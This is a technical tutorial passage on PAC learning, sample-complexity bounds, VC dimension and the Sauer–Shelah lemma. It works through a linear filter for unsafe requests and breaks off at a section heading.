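# PAC learning, VC dimension and what a sample-complexity guarantee asserts

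## Learning from a random sample: the setting and the terms

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what algorithms can learn from examples and how much data and computation they need. One of its main results is the sample-complexity guarantee, which gives a number of random examples large enough that, with a chosen confidence, the rule an algorithm learns from them will err on new examples from the same source no more often than a chosen limit. The usual framework for such guarantees is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the error limit. The number of examples needed depends on how rich a set of rules the algorithm can choose from, and the standard measure of this richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

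### A filter on 20 features

For example, a developer might train a filter to flag unsafe requests. The filter receives each request as 20 numbers, called features, such as the request's length or how often certain words occur in it. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and flags the request if the total reaches a threshold. Rules of this form are called linear, and training only has to learn the 20 weights and the threshold. The developer wants the filter to get at most 5% of new requests wrong (the accuracy parameter, ε = 0.05) and accepts a 1% chance that training misses this target (the confidence parameter, δ = 0.01).

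The theory represents the source of the requests as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a request's features and y is its correct label, safe or unsafe. D can be any distribution over such pairs. The learner (the algorithm that turns data into a rule) gets information about D only from the training data, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) stress in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Two requests with identical features can have different labels, since the 20 numbers in x do not capture everything about a request.

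The training sample consists of m labelled requests drawn independently from D. The requests are therefore independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and everything below depends on this assumption. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) notes in a footnote that how well the theory fits a problem depends on how plausible the i.i.d. assumption is for that problem. Users who reword their requests after the filter blocks them would violate it.

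Before seeing any data, the developer fixes a hypothesis class H, the set of prediction rules that the learner is compared against. Each rule in H is called a hypothesis. Here H is the set of all linear filters on 20 features, one for each choice of weights and threshold. The loss on a single prediction is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so a missed unsafe request and a false alarm count the same. The risk R(h) of a hypothesis h, also called its true error, is its expected loss on a fresh request from D, which for this loss is the probability that h gets the request wrong.

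Computing the risk requires knowing D, but the developer can compute the empirical risk, or training error, R̂(h), which is the fraction of the m training requests that h gets wrong. The natural way to learn is to choose a hypothesis in H with the lowest training error, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM specifies which hypotheses are acceptable outputs but not how to find one, and for some classes finding one is very slow.

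A proper learner must output a member of H, as ERM does by construction. An improper learner may output any rule, for example a majority vote among five linear filters, but the theory still compares its risk with that of the best single linear filter.

### Why training error misleads

Suppose first that the filter already exists. Someone wrote down its weights last year, and the m requests are new. Each request is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h), and R̂(h) is the fraction of wrong tosses. By the law of large numbers this fraction approaches R(h) as m grows, but that law gives no figure for any particular m. Hoeffding's inequality gives one. In *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a paper of 1963, Hoeffding bounded the chance that a sum of independent bounded variables strays far from its expected value. For a loss between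 0 and 1 the two-sided form is

Pr[ |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

For one fixed rule, the chance that its error on the sample differs from its true error by more than ε falls exponentially with the number of examples, m, whatever the distribution. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, measuring the error of last year's filter to within five percentage points with 99% confidence takes 1,060 requests.

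If the learner chooses the filter after looking at the sample, the developer can't apply the same inequality to the chosen filter's training error. The reason, as Mohri explains in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, is that the chosen rule depends on the sample. The m losses are independent of each other for a fixed h, but each loss of the rule that ERM returns depends on the whole sample, because ERM used the whole sample to choose that rule. The choice also favours rules that by chance make fewer errors on these requests than they would on average.

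This kind of luck is more likely when there are many rules. Suppose there are 2^20 rules (1,048,576), each with risk 1/2 and each right or wrong independently of the others. On a sample of 20 requests, a given rule has a 1 in 2^20 chance of getting every request right, but the chance that at least one rule does so is about 63%. In that case, ERM would return a rule with a training error of zero and a risk of 1/2.

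Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a more extreme example, a rule that memorizes the label of every point in the training sample and answers 0 for everything else. Its training error is zero on every sample, but in their example its true error is 1/2. A request filter built this way would flag exact copies of the unsafe requests it had seen and let every new one through. A linear filter cannot, in general, memorize its sample like this, which is a first hint that restricting the class helps prevent overfitting.

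One remedy is to set aside a second sample that is not used for training. The filter is fixed relative to that sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. This protection weakens once the developer uses the second sample to choose between filters. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats validation as another round of learning, with a smaller hypothesis class. Without a second sample, the fixed-rule formula is no longer a guarantee. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies the formula to a classifier's own training data, but only as a diagnostic, and checks by simulation how often it holds.

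### Two bounds for a finite class

The other remedy is to make it unlikely that any rule in the class will mislead the learner, whichever one the learner picks. This relies on the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The events need not be independent, which matters here because all the rules are evaluated on the same sample.

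The sum is useful only if it is finite, so we assume for now that the class is finite. We restrict each of the filter's 20 weights to 0 or 1 and fix the threshold in advance. The filter then adds up some of the features and ignores the others. There are 2^20 ways to set the weights, so the number of rules, |H|, is at most 2^20.

Suppose that some checklist in H has zero risk. The term for this case is realizable. The perfect checklist makes no mistakes on the sample, so whatever ERM returns makes none either. Call a rule bad if its risk is above ε. The proof, which *Understanding Machine Learning* gives in full, takes three steps:

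1. A bad rule gets one random request right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad rules. By the union bound, the chance that any of them gets through the sample without a mistake is at most |H| e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ as soon as

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the checklist, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 369.4, so 370 labelled requests are enough.

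A perfect checklist is a lot to hope for. Without one the setting is agnostic: nothing is assumed about the labels, and the learner competes with the best rule in the class, however bad that is. The proof now needs the training error of every rule in H to be close to its risk at the same time, a property known as uniform convergence. Hoeffding's inequality with ε/2 in place of ε covers one rule, and the union bound extends it to all of them, so the chance that any rule's training error is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2|H| exp(−mε²/2). Suppose that none is. Write ĥ for the rule that ERM returns and h* for the best rule in the class. Then

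R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h*) + ε/2 ≤ R(h*) + ε.

The middle step holds because ERM chose ĥ for having the lowest training error. The outer two are uniform convergence, used once for each rule, which is why the proof had to start from ε/2. Solving for m gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ),

and for the checklist this comes to about 15,330 requests.

That is about 41 times the realizable figure, and the guarantee is weaker. The parameter ε now limits how far the learned rule's risk can exceed the best rule's, and every rule in the class may miss the developer's 5% target. If the best checklist has a risk of 0.12, for example, the guarantee is only that the learned one has a risk of at most 0.17.

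*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the gap by what each proof has to establish. In the realizable case, the proof only has to exclude the event that a bad rule makes no mistakes on the sample. This doesn't require estimating error rates, because a single mistake is enough to eliminate a rule. In the agnostic case, every rule may make mistakes, so the sample has to distinguish, for example, a rule that errs 12% of the time from one that errs 18% of the time. That takes many more observations, which is why the bound contains 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

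Both bounds grow logarithmically with the number of rules. Mohri reads log₂|H| as the number of bits needed to name one rule in the class, which is 20 for the checklist, one for each weight. Each further bit doubles the class and requires about 14 more examples in the realizable case and about 555 in the agnostic one. The bounds also grow logarithmically with 1/δ, so going from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.001 adds only 46 examples to the 370 in the realizable case. Both sample sizes are upper bounds that are enough for any distribution the assumptions allow, and a smaller sample may do.

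### Two origins

The theory has statistical and computational origins. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, started from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the frequency of one event in repeated trials converges to its probability. They asked when this holds for a whole class of events at once, using a single sample, and observed that it can fail even in very simple examples. They had drafted these results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, started from the theory of computation and asked what a machine could learn, without explicit programming, in a feasible number of steps. He assumed that examples came from an arbitrary distribution found in nature and required the learner to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some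 fixed power of the problem size and the required precision. He used a single parameter h, allowing an error of 1/h and a failure probability of 1/h, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later authors used two parameters, and many dropped the time limit from the basic definition to study the number of examples separately.

### When the class is infinite

The checklist was a stand-in for the real filter, which has real-valued weights. The filter's hypothesis class H is therefore infinite, so ln|H| is infinite and neither bound gives any guarantee.

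There is a quick fix, which *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the discretization trick. A computer stores each weight in a limited number of bits, typically 64. The filter has 21 numbers, 20 weights and a threshold, so the machine can represent at most 2^1344 filters. The agnostic bound comes to about 749,500 requests. This is usable as a rough estimate, but it depends on the number of bits, which has little to do with learning. Storing the same numbers in 32 bits lowers the figure to about 376,900, although the two versions of the filter would flag almost exactly the same requests.

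Counting rules can greatly overestimate the sample size needed, as a simpler filter shows. Suppose the filter flags a request when a single feature is above a cutoff, and that some cutoff is perfect. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs. Consider the stretch of values just below the perfect cutoff that holds a fraction ε of all requests, and the matching stretch just above it. If the sample contains a request from each, then any cutoff that fits the sample lies within one of these stretches, and its risk is at most ε. A sample of m requests misses a given stretch with probability at most e^(−εm). By the union bound, the sample hits both stretches with probability at least 1 − δ if m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ), which is 106 requests however many bits the machine uses.

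The class is infinite, but the learner can go wrong in only two ways, by setting the cutoff too low or too high. Mohri gives a similar proof for rectangles in the plane, using four strips instead of two stretches, and warns that such arguments depend on the geometry of the particular class and are hard to carry over to others. A linear filter on 20 features has no obvious short list of ways to go wrong. A general bound needs a quantity to replace ln|H| that stays finite for this filter and does not change with the number format.

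## Stating the claim: accuracy, confidence and what is random

The bound will make the same kind of claim as the two bounds for the checklist, whatever replaces ln|H|. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) gives the standard definition of that claim in a realizable and an agnostic version.

### The two definitions

A learner A PAC learns a class H if there is a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D under which some rule in H has zero risk, and every sample size m ≥ m(ε, δ),

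Pr[ R(A(S)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here S is a sample of m examples drawn independently from D, and A(S) is the rule that A returns after training on S. The agnostic definition allows every distribution D and measures the learner against the best rule in the class:

Pr[ R(A(S)) ≤ inf R(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where inf R(h) is the lowest risk in H, or the value that the risks in H approach if no rule attains it. An agnostic learner also meets the realizable definition, because in that case inf R(h) is zero.

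The learner and the function m(ε, δ) come before D in the definition, so neither can depend on D, and the developer can work out the sample size before collecting any data. The inequality must hold even if an opponent who knows the learner and m picks the worst possible D.

If "every distribution" came first, each D would have its own sufficient sample size, and the developer, who doesn't know D, couldn't compute it. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) give an example where a similar change of order determines whether a class is PAC learnable. Suppose the correct filter flags requests whose score on one feature falls in any of s separate bands, where s can be any whole number. For each s some sample size is enough, but that size grows with s without limit. No single function m(ε, δ) is therefore enough for every s, and the class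 is not PAC learnable. Blumer and colleagues still describe a learning algorithm for it that they consider very practical.

Definitions differ slightly between authors. Sutherland requires the learner to return a rule in H, while Blumer and colleagues let it return rules from a different class. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, also require the sample size to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

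### What δ measures

The definition involves chance in two places. The risk R(A(S)) is an average over fresh requests, and the probability outside it is over training samples and any coin flips the learner makes. Blumer and colleagues write W for the set of samples on which the learner returns a rule with risk above ε, and δ is an upper bound on the probability of drawing a sample in W. MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* describes δ more loosely as the probability of a non-representative sample.

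Once the developer has drawn the sample and trained the filter, the sample is either in W or not, and the filter's risk is a fixed but unknown number, perhaps 0.03 or 0.07. The 99% describes the procedure. If many developers each drew their own sample and trained in the same way, at most about 1 in 100 would end up with a filter that misses the 5% target. To give the probability that a particular filter is bad, given its sample, the developer would also need to know how likely each D was beforehand, and the definition assumes nothing about that.

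The definition puts no limit on how bad the rule can be when the sample is in W. In the realizable case this gives a simple bound on the average. With probability at least 1 − δ the risk is at most ε, and otherwise it is at most 1, so the risk averaged over training samples is at most

(1 − δ)ε + δ ≤ ε + δ.

For the developer's settings, the left-hand side is 0.0595, so if someone draws a sample, trains a filter and tries it on one fresh request, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5.95%.

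That average can hide large differences between requests. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider how often the learned rule gets one fixed request wrong over repeated draws of the training sample. They show that the rule is wrong less than half the time for at least a 1 − 2(ε + δ) fraction of requests, here 88%. The other 12% could be requests that most training runs get wrong.

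Cohen and colleagues also describe a rare group missing from the sample. If 1% of requests come from such a group, a sample of 370 contains none of them with probability 0.99^370, or about 2.4%. The learner then has no evidence about the group, and the filter may get all of the group's requests wrong. The filter's risk could still be as low as 1%, well inside the target, so this training run would count as a success under the definition. If several companies train on the same sample, their filters can all fail on that group.

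An algorithm can have low average risk and still need many examples for a PAC guarantee. In *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) studied an algorithm whose average risk is the best possible, up to a constant factor. For rules that flag at most one point each, its average risk after m training examples is at most 1/(m + 1). Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity is far above its average, turns this into a PAC guarantee, but one that requires 1,999 examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that, for some versions of the algorithm, no proof can lower this number by more than a constant factor. They built a version that has risk 1/2 on about one in 2m training samples, while its average risk stays near 1/m.

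A standard fix is to split the sample into roughly ln(1/δ) parts, train a rule on each and keep the best one. This multiplies the error bound by ln(1/δ), whereas in the optimal bound ln(1/δ) is only an added term.

### A threshold, worked exactly

For the filter that flags a request when one feature is at or above a cutoff c, 106 requests were enough for any cutoff that fits the sample. Fewer are enough for a learner that sets its cutoff at the smallest feature value among the unsafe requests in the sample and flags nothing if there are none.

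This cutoff is never below c, so the filter raises no false alarms. All its errors are unsafe requests between c and the learned cutoff. Of the two stretches in the earlier proof, only the one above c therefore matters. (If fewer than a fraction ε of all requests lie above c, the risk can't exceed ε.) If even one training request falls in this stretch, the risk is at most ε. Each request misses the stretch with probability at most 1 − ε, so

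Pr[ R(A(S)) > ε ] ≤ (1 − ε)^m.

At ε = 0.05, the bound (1 − ε)^m is just above 0.01 for m = 89 and just below it for m = 90, so 90 requests are enough to keep the failure probability below 0.01. If the feature varies continuously and at least 5% of requests are unsafe, the failure probability equals this bound, so 89 requests would be too few. Schapire and Cofer prove the two-sided version, where the bound is twice as large.

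Because the formula is exact in that case, it also gives the whole range of outcomes. With 90 requests, the average risk is about 1.1% and half of all training samples lead to a risk below 0.8%, while only unlucky samples lead to a risk near the 5% limit.

Suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.60. A developer whose smallest unsafe example is at 0.63 gets a filter with a risk of 3%. Another, whose smallest is at 0.67, gets one with a risk of 7%. Both filters have zero training error, and neither developer can tell from the sample what their filter's risk is.

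This learner also fits the original definition. Valiant required that the learned program never output yes when it should not, which he called one-sided error, and noted that other classes might require allowing errors in both directions. His learner received random positive examples and could also query an oracle about whether an input of its choice was a positive example. The cutoff can be learned from the random positive examples alone.

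### What the claim assumes

The figure of 90 depends on five assumptions, and the training data can reveal some violations but not others.

**Independence.** Suppose the 90 logged requests come from nine users who each sent the same request ten times. The sample then contains only nine independent draws, and the chance of missing the target can be as high as 0.95^9, or 63%, instead of 1%. Exact copies are easy to spot, but ten rewordings by one user are harder to recognize unless the log records who sent each request.

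**One unchanging distribution.** Take the developer whose filter has its cutoff at 0.63 when the correct one is 0.60. Unsafe requests between the two values make up 3% of traffic. After launch, users whose requests the filter blocks reword them until they get through, and every unsafe request that gets through has a value in this gap. If such requests grow to 40% of traffic, the risk is at least 40%. The training data can't show this, since the developer collected them before the change. Freshly labelled requests would. (A drift during the collection period is easier to detect, by comparing early requests with late ones.)

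**A class fixed in advance.** Cofer recorded a classroom exercise in which Schapire asked each student to write down a 0 or a 1 for every number from 1 to 30. Schapire had generated the correct labels by coin flips, so no student could expect an error below 50%. The best student had an error of 20% on the numbers 1 to 10, which served as training data, and 40% on the next ten. With many students guessing, one was likely to do well on the training data by luck.

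The students' answers form a legitimate class, and a bound calculated for all of them would allow for this. It would be a mistake to pick the winner afterwards and treat it as a class of one. A developer makes the same mistake by trying a cutoff on each of the 20 features, keeping the feature that fits best and quoting the figure of 90 for it. The final data set looks the same whether the developer tried one feature or all 20, so only a record of what was tried, or a new sample, would reveal the problem.

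**Bounded loss.** A loss of 0 or 1 is bounded, but a developer may want to weight errors by the harm they do. Suppose one request in 10,000 leads to a loss of a million and all others to a loss of zero. The expected loss is 100, but a sample of 370 requests has a 96% chance of containing no such request, and then its average loss is zero. For any sample size, some distribution has a large loss too rare to appear in most samples. In Sutherland's bound for finite classes, the sample size grows with the square of the range of the loss, so doubling the largest possible loss quadruples the required sample size. If the loss has no maximum, the bound gives no figure. Guarantees for unbounded losses need some other assumption about how rare large losses are.

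**Realizability.** Suppose that the correct cutoff is 0.50 on an evenly spread feature and that annotators mislabel 2% of requests. If they mark a safe request at 0.20 as unsafe, the learned cutoff drops to 0.20 or lower, and the filter flags a large share of safe requests. With 90 training requests, the filter misses the 5% error target about 56% of the time, even when errors are counted only against the correct labels. The developer can usually detect this violation from the data. If any request labelled safe has a higher value than one labelled unsafe, no cutoff fits the sample, so the developer knows that the class contains no perfect rule for these labels. Finding a cutoff that fits is weaker evidence that a perfect rule exists, because a small amount of noise can go unnoticed in 90 requests.

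Blumer and colleagues mention noisy data and a target outside the class as reasons to use the larger sample sizes of the agnostic setting. That setting drops the realizability assumption but keeps the other four, including an unchanging distribution and a class fixed in advance, which are the two hardest to check from the training data.

### The price of confidence

Because the bounds grow only logarithmically with 1/δ, even a very small δ requires relatively few extra examples. In the finite realizable bound, moving from δ = 0.01 to δ = 10^−6 at ε = 0.05 adds ln(10,000)/0.05, or about 184 examples, whatever the size of the class. For the checklist, the total rises from 370 to 554. Keeping δ at 0.01 and making ε ten times smaller, at 0.005, raises the total from 370 to 3,694.

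For the threshold, each further request multiplies the failure probability by 0.95, so about 45 more requests cut it to a tenth, and 270 bring it below one in a million. Reducing ε narrows the stretch that the sample has to hit, so the number of requests needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. In the agnostic bound, raising confidence also adds relatively few requests (the same change in δ adds about 7,400 to 15,330), while improving accuracy requires an even larger increase.

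A very small δ is therefore easy to obtain, but it covers only bad luck in sampling. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the developer's log contains hidden duplicates or that users will change their behaviour, lowering δ from 0.01 to 10^−6 does little to make the filter more trustworthy. The developer would often do better to use the extra requests to reduce ε or to check the assumptions.

### Two samples, two rules

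Under the PAC definition, two training samples can lead to different rules. With a continuous feature, two developers who each set the cutoff at their smallest unsafe example will almost certainly get different cutoffs. If both meet the 5% target, their filters disagree on at most 10% of requests, since each differs from the correct labels on at most 5%. There is no such limit when no rule is perfect. Two rules can then have nearly the same risk and still disagree on much of the domain, as Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025) point out in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*.

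In some situations one would want the same rule. An auditor could retrain on a new sample and check that the developer had not picked the training data selectively, a use that Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, suggest. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced a definition for this purpose. A learner is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution D,

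Pr[ A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from D and r is the learner's internal randomness, the same in both runs. A replicable PAC learner must meet this condition in addition to the usual one.

Shared randomness helps separate teams report the same result by letting them round their estimates in the same way. Say two teams estimate the share of unsafe requests and get 0.212 and 0.218. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.1, shift all the cells by the same random amount, and each report the centre of the cell that contains their estimate. The reports differ only if a boundary falls between the two estimates, which happens with probability 6%. If the boundaries were fixed in advance, the true share could lie exactly on one, and the teams' estimates would often fall on opposite sides of it. Larsen and colleagues note that even estimating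 an average replicably is impossible without shared randomness.

Rounding doesn't work for cutoffs, because a distribution can pack nearly all requests into an interval narrower than any cell, where a tiny shift of the cutoff changes the label of most of them. Hopkins and colleagues cite a proof that cutoffs on the real line have no replicable learner at all, even though 90 examples are enough to learn them in the ordinary sense. The linear filter on 20 features has none either, since setting 19 of its weights to zero turns it into a cutoff filter.

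Replicable learning becomes possible if the feature takes only finitely many values, 0 to n. *Stability is Stable* (2023) gives a learner whose sample size depends on n through log* n, the number of times one must take logarithms before the result is at most 1. For 64-bit numbers, log* n is 5. The number format therefore has a small effect on this learner's sample size, although the earlier figure of 90 examples does not depend on it.

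Learning a finite class replicably can require more examples than ordinary learning. Larsen and colleagues construct classes for which a replicable learner in the realizable case needs about (log|H|)^(3/2)/ε examples, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, while an ordinary learner needs about log|H|/ε. They also give a learner for those classes that nearly matches the bound. It is not known whether some other class requires (log|H|)², as in the agnostic case. Lowering the failure probability δ still requires few extra examples. *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) shows that for many problems, including finite classes, the learner can use one part of the data for replicability and another to reduce δ, so the examples needed for a smaller δ form a separate added term that does not depend on ρ.

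An auditor may accept rules that are not identical. Hopkins and colleagues show that if two runs need only agree on most requests, every PAC-learnable class has a learner that meets this weaker requirement. For cutoffs in the agnostic setting, such a learner needs about 1/(ρ²ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. They also consider a version in which the rules must still be identical but the two runs share a pool of unlabelled requests. This too works for every learnable class, but the number of labelled examples grows with the square of the class's capacity instead of in proportion to it.

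## Measuring the capacity of a hypothesis class

The bounds for finite classes contain ln|H|, which is infinite for the linear filter. But a sample of m requests can be labelled in only 2^m ways, since each request is either flagged or not. Filters that flag the same requests in the sample have the same training error, so we can group them together, and even an infinite class forms at most 2^m groups. Many classes form far fewer, and the standard measures of capacity are based on counting these groups.

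### Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

The growth function τ(m) is the largest number of different labellings that the rules in H can give to any m points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis calculated it for a few classes, including one equivalent to the single-feature cutoff filter. On m different values, the filter's labelling depends only on how many reach the cutoff, which can be any number from 0 to m, so τ(m) = m + 1. The filter can therefore label a sample of 90 requests in at most 91 of the 2^90 possible ways. At the other extreme, the class of all open subsets of the segment from 0 to 1 gives all 2^m labellings for every m.

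A class shatters a set of m points if it gives them all 2^m labellings. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. Equivalently, d is the largest m for which τ(m) = 2^m. (Some authors use the first size at which shattering fails, which is one higher.)

If a class shatters a set, the labels of some points in the set give no information about the labels of the others, because however the others are labeled, some rule in the class fits all the labels. Yehudayoff, in *Learning*, describes a shattered set of d points as one on which the learner has "no context". A class is PAC learnable exactly when there is a finite limit on the size d of the sets it shatters.

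### Computing it in two parts

To show that a class has VC dimension d, one has to

1. exhibit one set of d points that the class shatters, and
2. show that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points.

The first part shows that the dimension is at least d, and the second that it is at most d.

The cutoff filter has d = 1. It can flag a single point or leave it unflagged, depending on where the cutoff is. Given any two points, it can't flag the lower one without also flagging the higher one.

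If the filter instead flags values inside an interval, the class of possible filters shatters the points 1 and 2, since an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. The class can't shatter any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Its VC dimension d is therefore 2.

The class of rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes shatters the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), because the smallest rectangle around any group of them leaves out the rest. It cannot shatter any set of five points. From any such set, pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point. At least one point is left over, and any rectangle that contains the chosen points also contains it. No rectangle therefore flags all the points except that one, so d = 4. In n dimensions the same argument gives d = 2n, so a filter that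 sets an allowed range for each of 20 features has d = 40.

### The linear filter

A linear filter on n features has d = n + 1. To show that d is at least n + 1, we use the request whose features are all 0 and the n requests with a single feature equal to 1 and the others 0. For any labelling of these requests, we give a feature weight 1 if its request should be flagged and −1 if not. The threshold is −1/2 if the all-zero request should be flagged and 1/2 if not. The single-feature requests then total 1 or −1 and the all-zero request totals 0, so each falls on the correct side of the threshold.

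The second part uses Radon's theorem, by which any n + 2 points in n dimensions can be split into two groups such that some point p is a weighted average of each group. In the plane, for example, four points either have one inside the triangle formed by the other three, or form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross at p. (If some of them lie on one line, p may lie on an edge.) Ghoshdastidar (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Learning*, writes out the argument:

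1. Look for numbers a₁, …, aₙ₊₂, not all zero, with Σaᵢ = 0 and Σaᵢxᵢ = 0. These are n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns, so a solution exists.
2. Put the points with positive aᵢ in one group and those with negative aᵢ in the other. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equations and dividing by the sum of the positive aᵢ gives the same point p as a weighted average of either group.
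3. Suppose that a linear filter flags the whole first group and none of the second. Its total at p is an average of totals that reach the threshold, so it reaches the threshold. It is also an average of totals below the threshold, so it is below the threshold. This is a contradiction, and the filter can't produce that labelling.

With 20 features, the running example has d = 21. The dimension is still 21 if the filters are restricted to 64-bit or 32-bit numbers. Each restricted class is a subset of the full class, so its dimension is at most 21, and it contains all the filters used in the first part, so its dimension is at least 21.

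A finite class can shatter m points only if it has at least 2^m rules, so d is at most log₂|H|. The checklist class has 2^20 rules, so its d is at most 20. It reaches 20 if the features allow 20 requests that each have a different feature equal to the threshold and the rest equal to 0. Going from about a million checklists to infinitely many linear filters then raises the capacity by only one. The bound can be very loose. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a class of k cutoffs on the numbers 1 to k, which has d = 1 however large k is.

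The capacity also depends on which requests can occur. Burges (1998) proves in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that linear rules shatter a set of points exactly when taking one of the points as the origin leaves the others linearly independent. If the 20 features are shares that always add up to 1, all requests lie in a 19-dimensional space, so d falls to 20.

For many other classes, d can be found by counting functions. If each rule in a class flags x whenever a weighted sum of the same fixed functions of x is positive, and the weights can take any real values, then d is the number of linearly independent functions in the sum. The linear filter has 21, the 20 features and a constant. Adding the 20 squares of the features and the 190 products of two different features raises d to 231.

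### Parameters are an unreliable guide

In the examples so far, d equals the number of parameters that specify a rule. This is common but not always true. For example, if the developer writes each weight as the sum of two numbers, the filter has 41 parameters instead of 21, but the class and its dimension stay the same.

It can also fail in the other direction. Consider a filter with one feature x and one parameter α that flags a request when sin(αx) is positive. Its VC dimension is infinite. Burges credits the example to Levin and Denker, and uses the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with the i-th point equal to 10^(−i). For any desired labelling, set

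α = π(1 + the sum of 10^i over all points i that should not be flagged).

Suppose only the second of three points should stay unflagged. Then α = 101π, and the three values of αx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine repeats every 2π, so the first value has the same sine as 0.1π. The three sines are therefore positive, negative and positive, which leaves only the second point unflagged.

This works for any number of points because α/π is a whole number whose decimal digits, all 0 or 1, encode the labels. Multiplying by the j-th point moves the decimal point j places to the left, which puts the digit for that point in the units place. The digits before it add an even multiple of π, which doesn't change the sine. The digits after it add a positive fraction of π. The sine is therefore negative if the units digit is 1 and positive if it is 0.

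The parameter α stores the labels, so labeling more points requires more digits. If the machine stores α in 64 bits, there are at most 2^64 rules, so d is at most 64. The number format matters for this class, unlike for the linear filter.

Natural classes can have infinite VC dimension. Ghoshdastidar's example is convex polygons with any number of sides. For any set of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are the points to be flagged excludes all the others. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* adds the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point and can therefore fit any labelling of any training set. Burges notes that this rule can still perform well in practice despite its infinite capacity.

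### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

By definition, a class with VC dimension d misses at least one labelling of every set of d + 1 points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that on larger sets it misses nearly all of them. If H has VC dimension d, then for every m

τ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ d ≥ 1 the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. For fixed d this grows like a power of m, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with each new point.

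For rectangles, d = 4. With 100 points the bound is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 = 4,087,976

labellings, out of 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. For the linear filter and 1,000 requests, the simpler form gives fewer than 2^148 labellings out of 2^1000.

The proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* establishes a stronger claim: on any m points, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets that the class shatters, counting the empty set. The cutoff filter illustrates this on three points. It gives four labellings, and it shatters four subsets, the empty set and the three single points. The proof is by induction on m:

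1. Set one point c aside and list the labellings of the other m − 1 points. Each can be extended to c in one or two ways, so the total number of labellings is the length of the list plus the number of entries that can be extended both ways.
2. By the induction hypothesis, the list is no longer than the number of shattered subsets that leave out c.
3. Apply the hypothesis again to the entries that can be extended both ways. There are at most as many of them as there are subsets they shatter. Adding c to any such subset gives another shattered subset, because both labels of c are available. The number of these entries is therefore at most the number of shattered subsets that contain c.

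Adding the two counts proves the claim. The lemma follows because no shattered subset has more than d points, and the sum in the lemma is the number of subsets with at most d points.

The bound is the best possible in terms of d and m alone, because the class of rules that flag at most d points reaches it. Intervals also reach it, with m(m + 1)/2 + 1 labellings.

The lemma implies that τ(m) either equals 2^m for every m or grows no faster than a polynomial in m. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved this in 1971 with the weaker bound m^(d+1) + 1, which is about 10 billion for the 100 points above. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, traces the result to their three-page paper of 1968, which stated it without proof, and credits Sauer with the optimal bound in 1972. Sauer told Bottou that he heard the question from Paul Erdős, who was visiting Calgary. Shelah also published the result in 1972. Perles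 proved it too, and some authors add his name to the lemma.

### Two common mistakes

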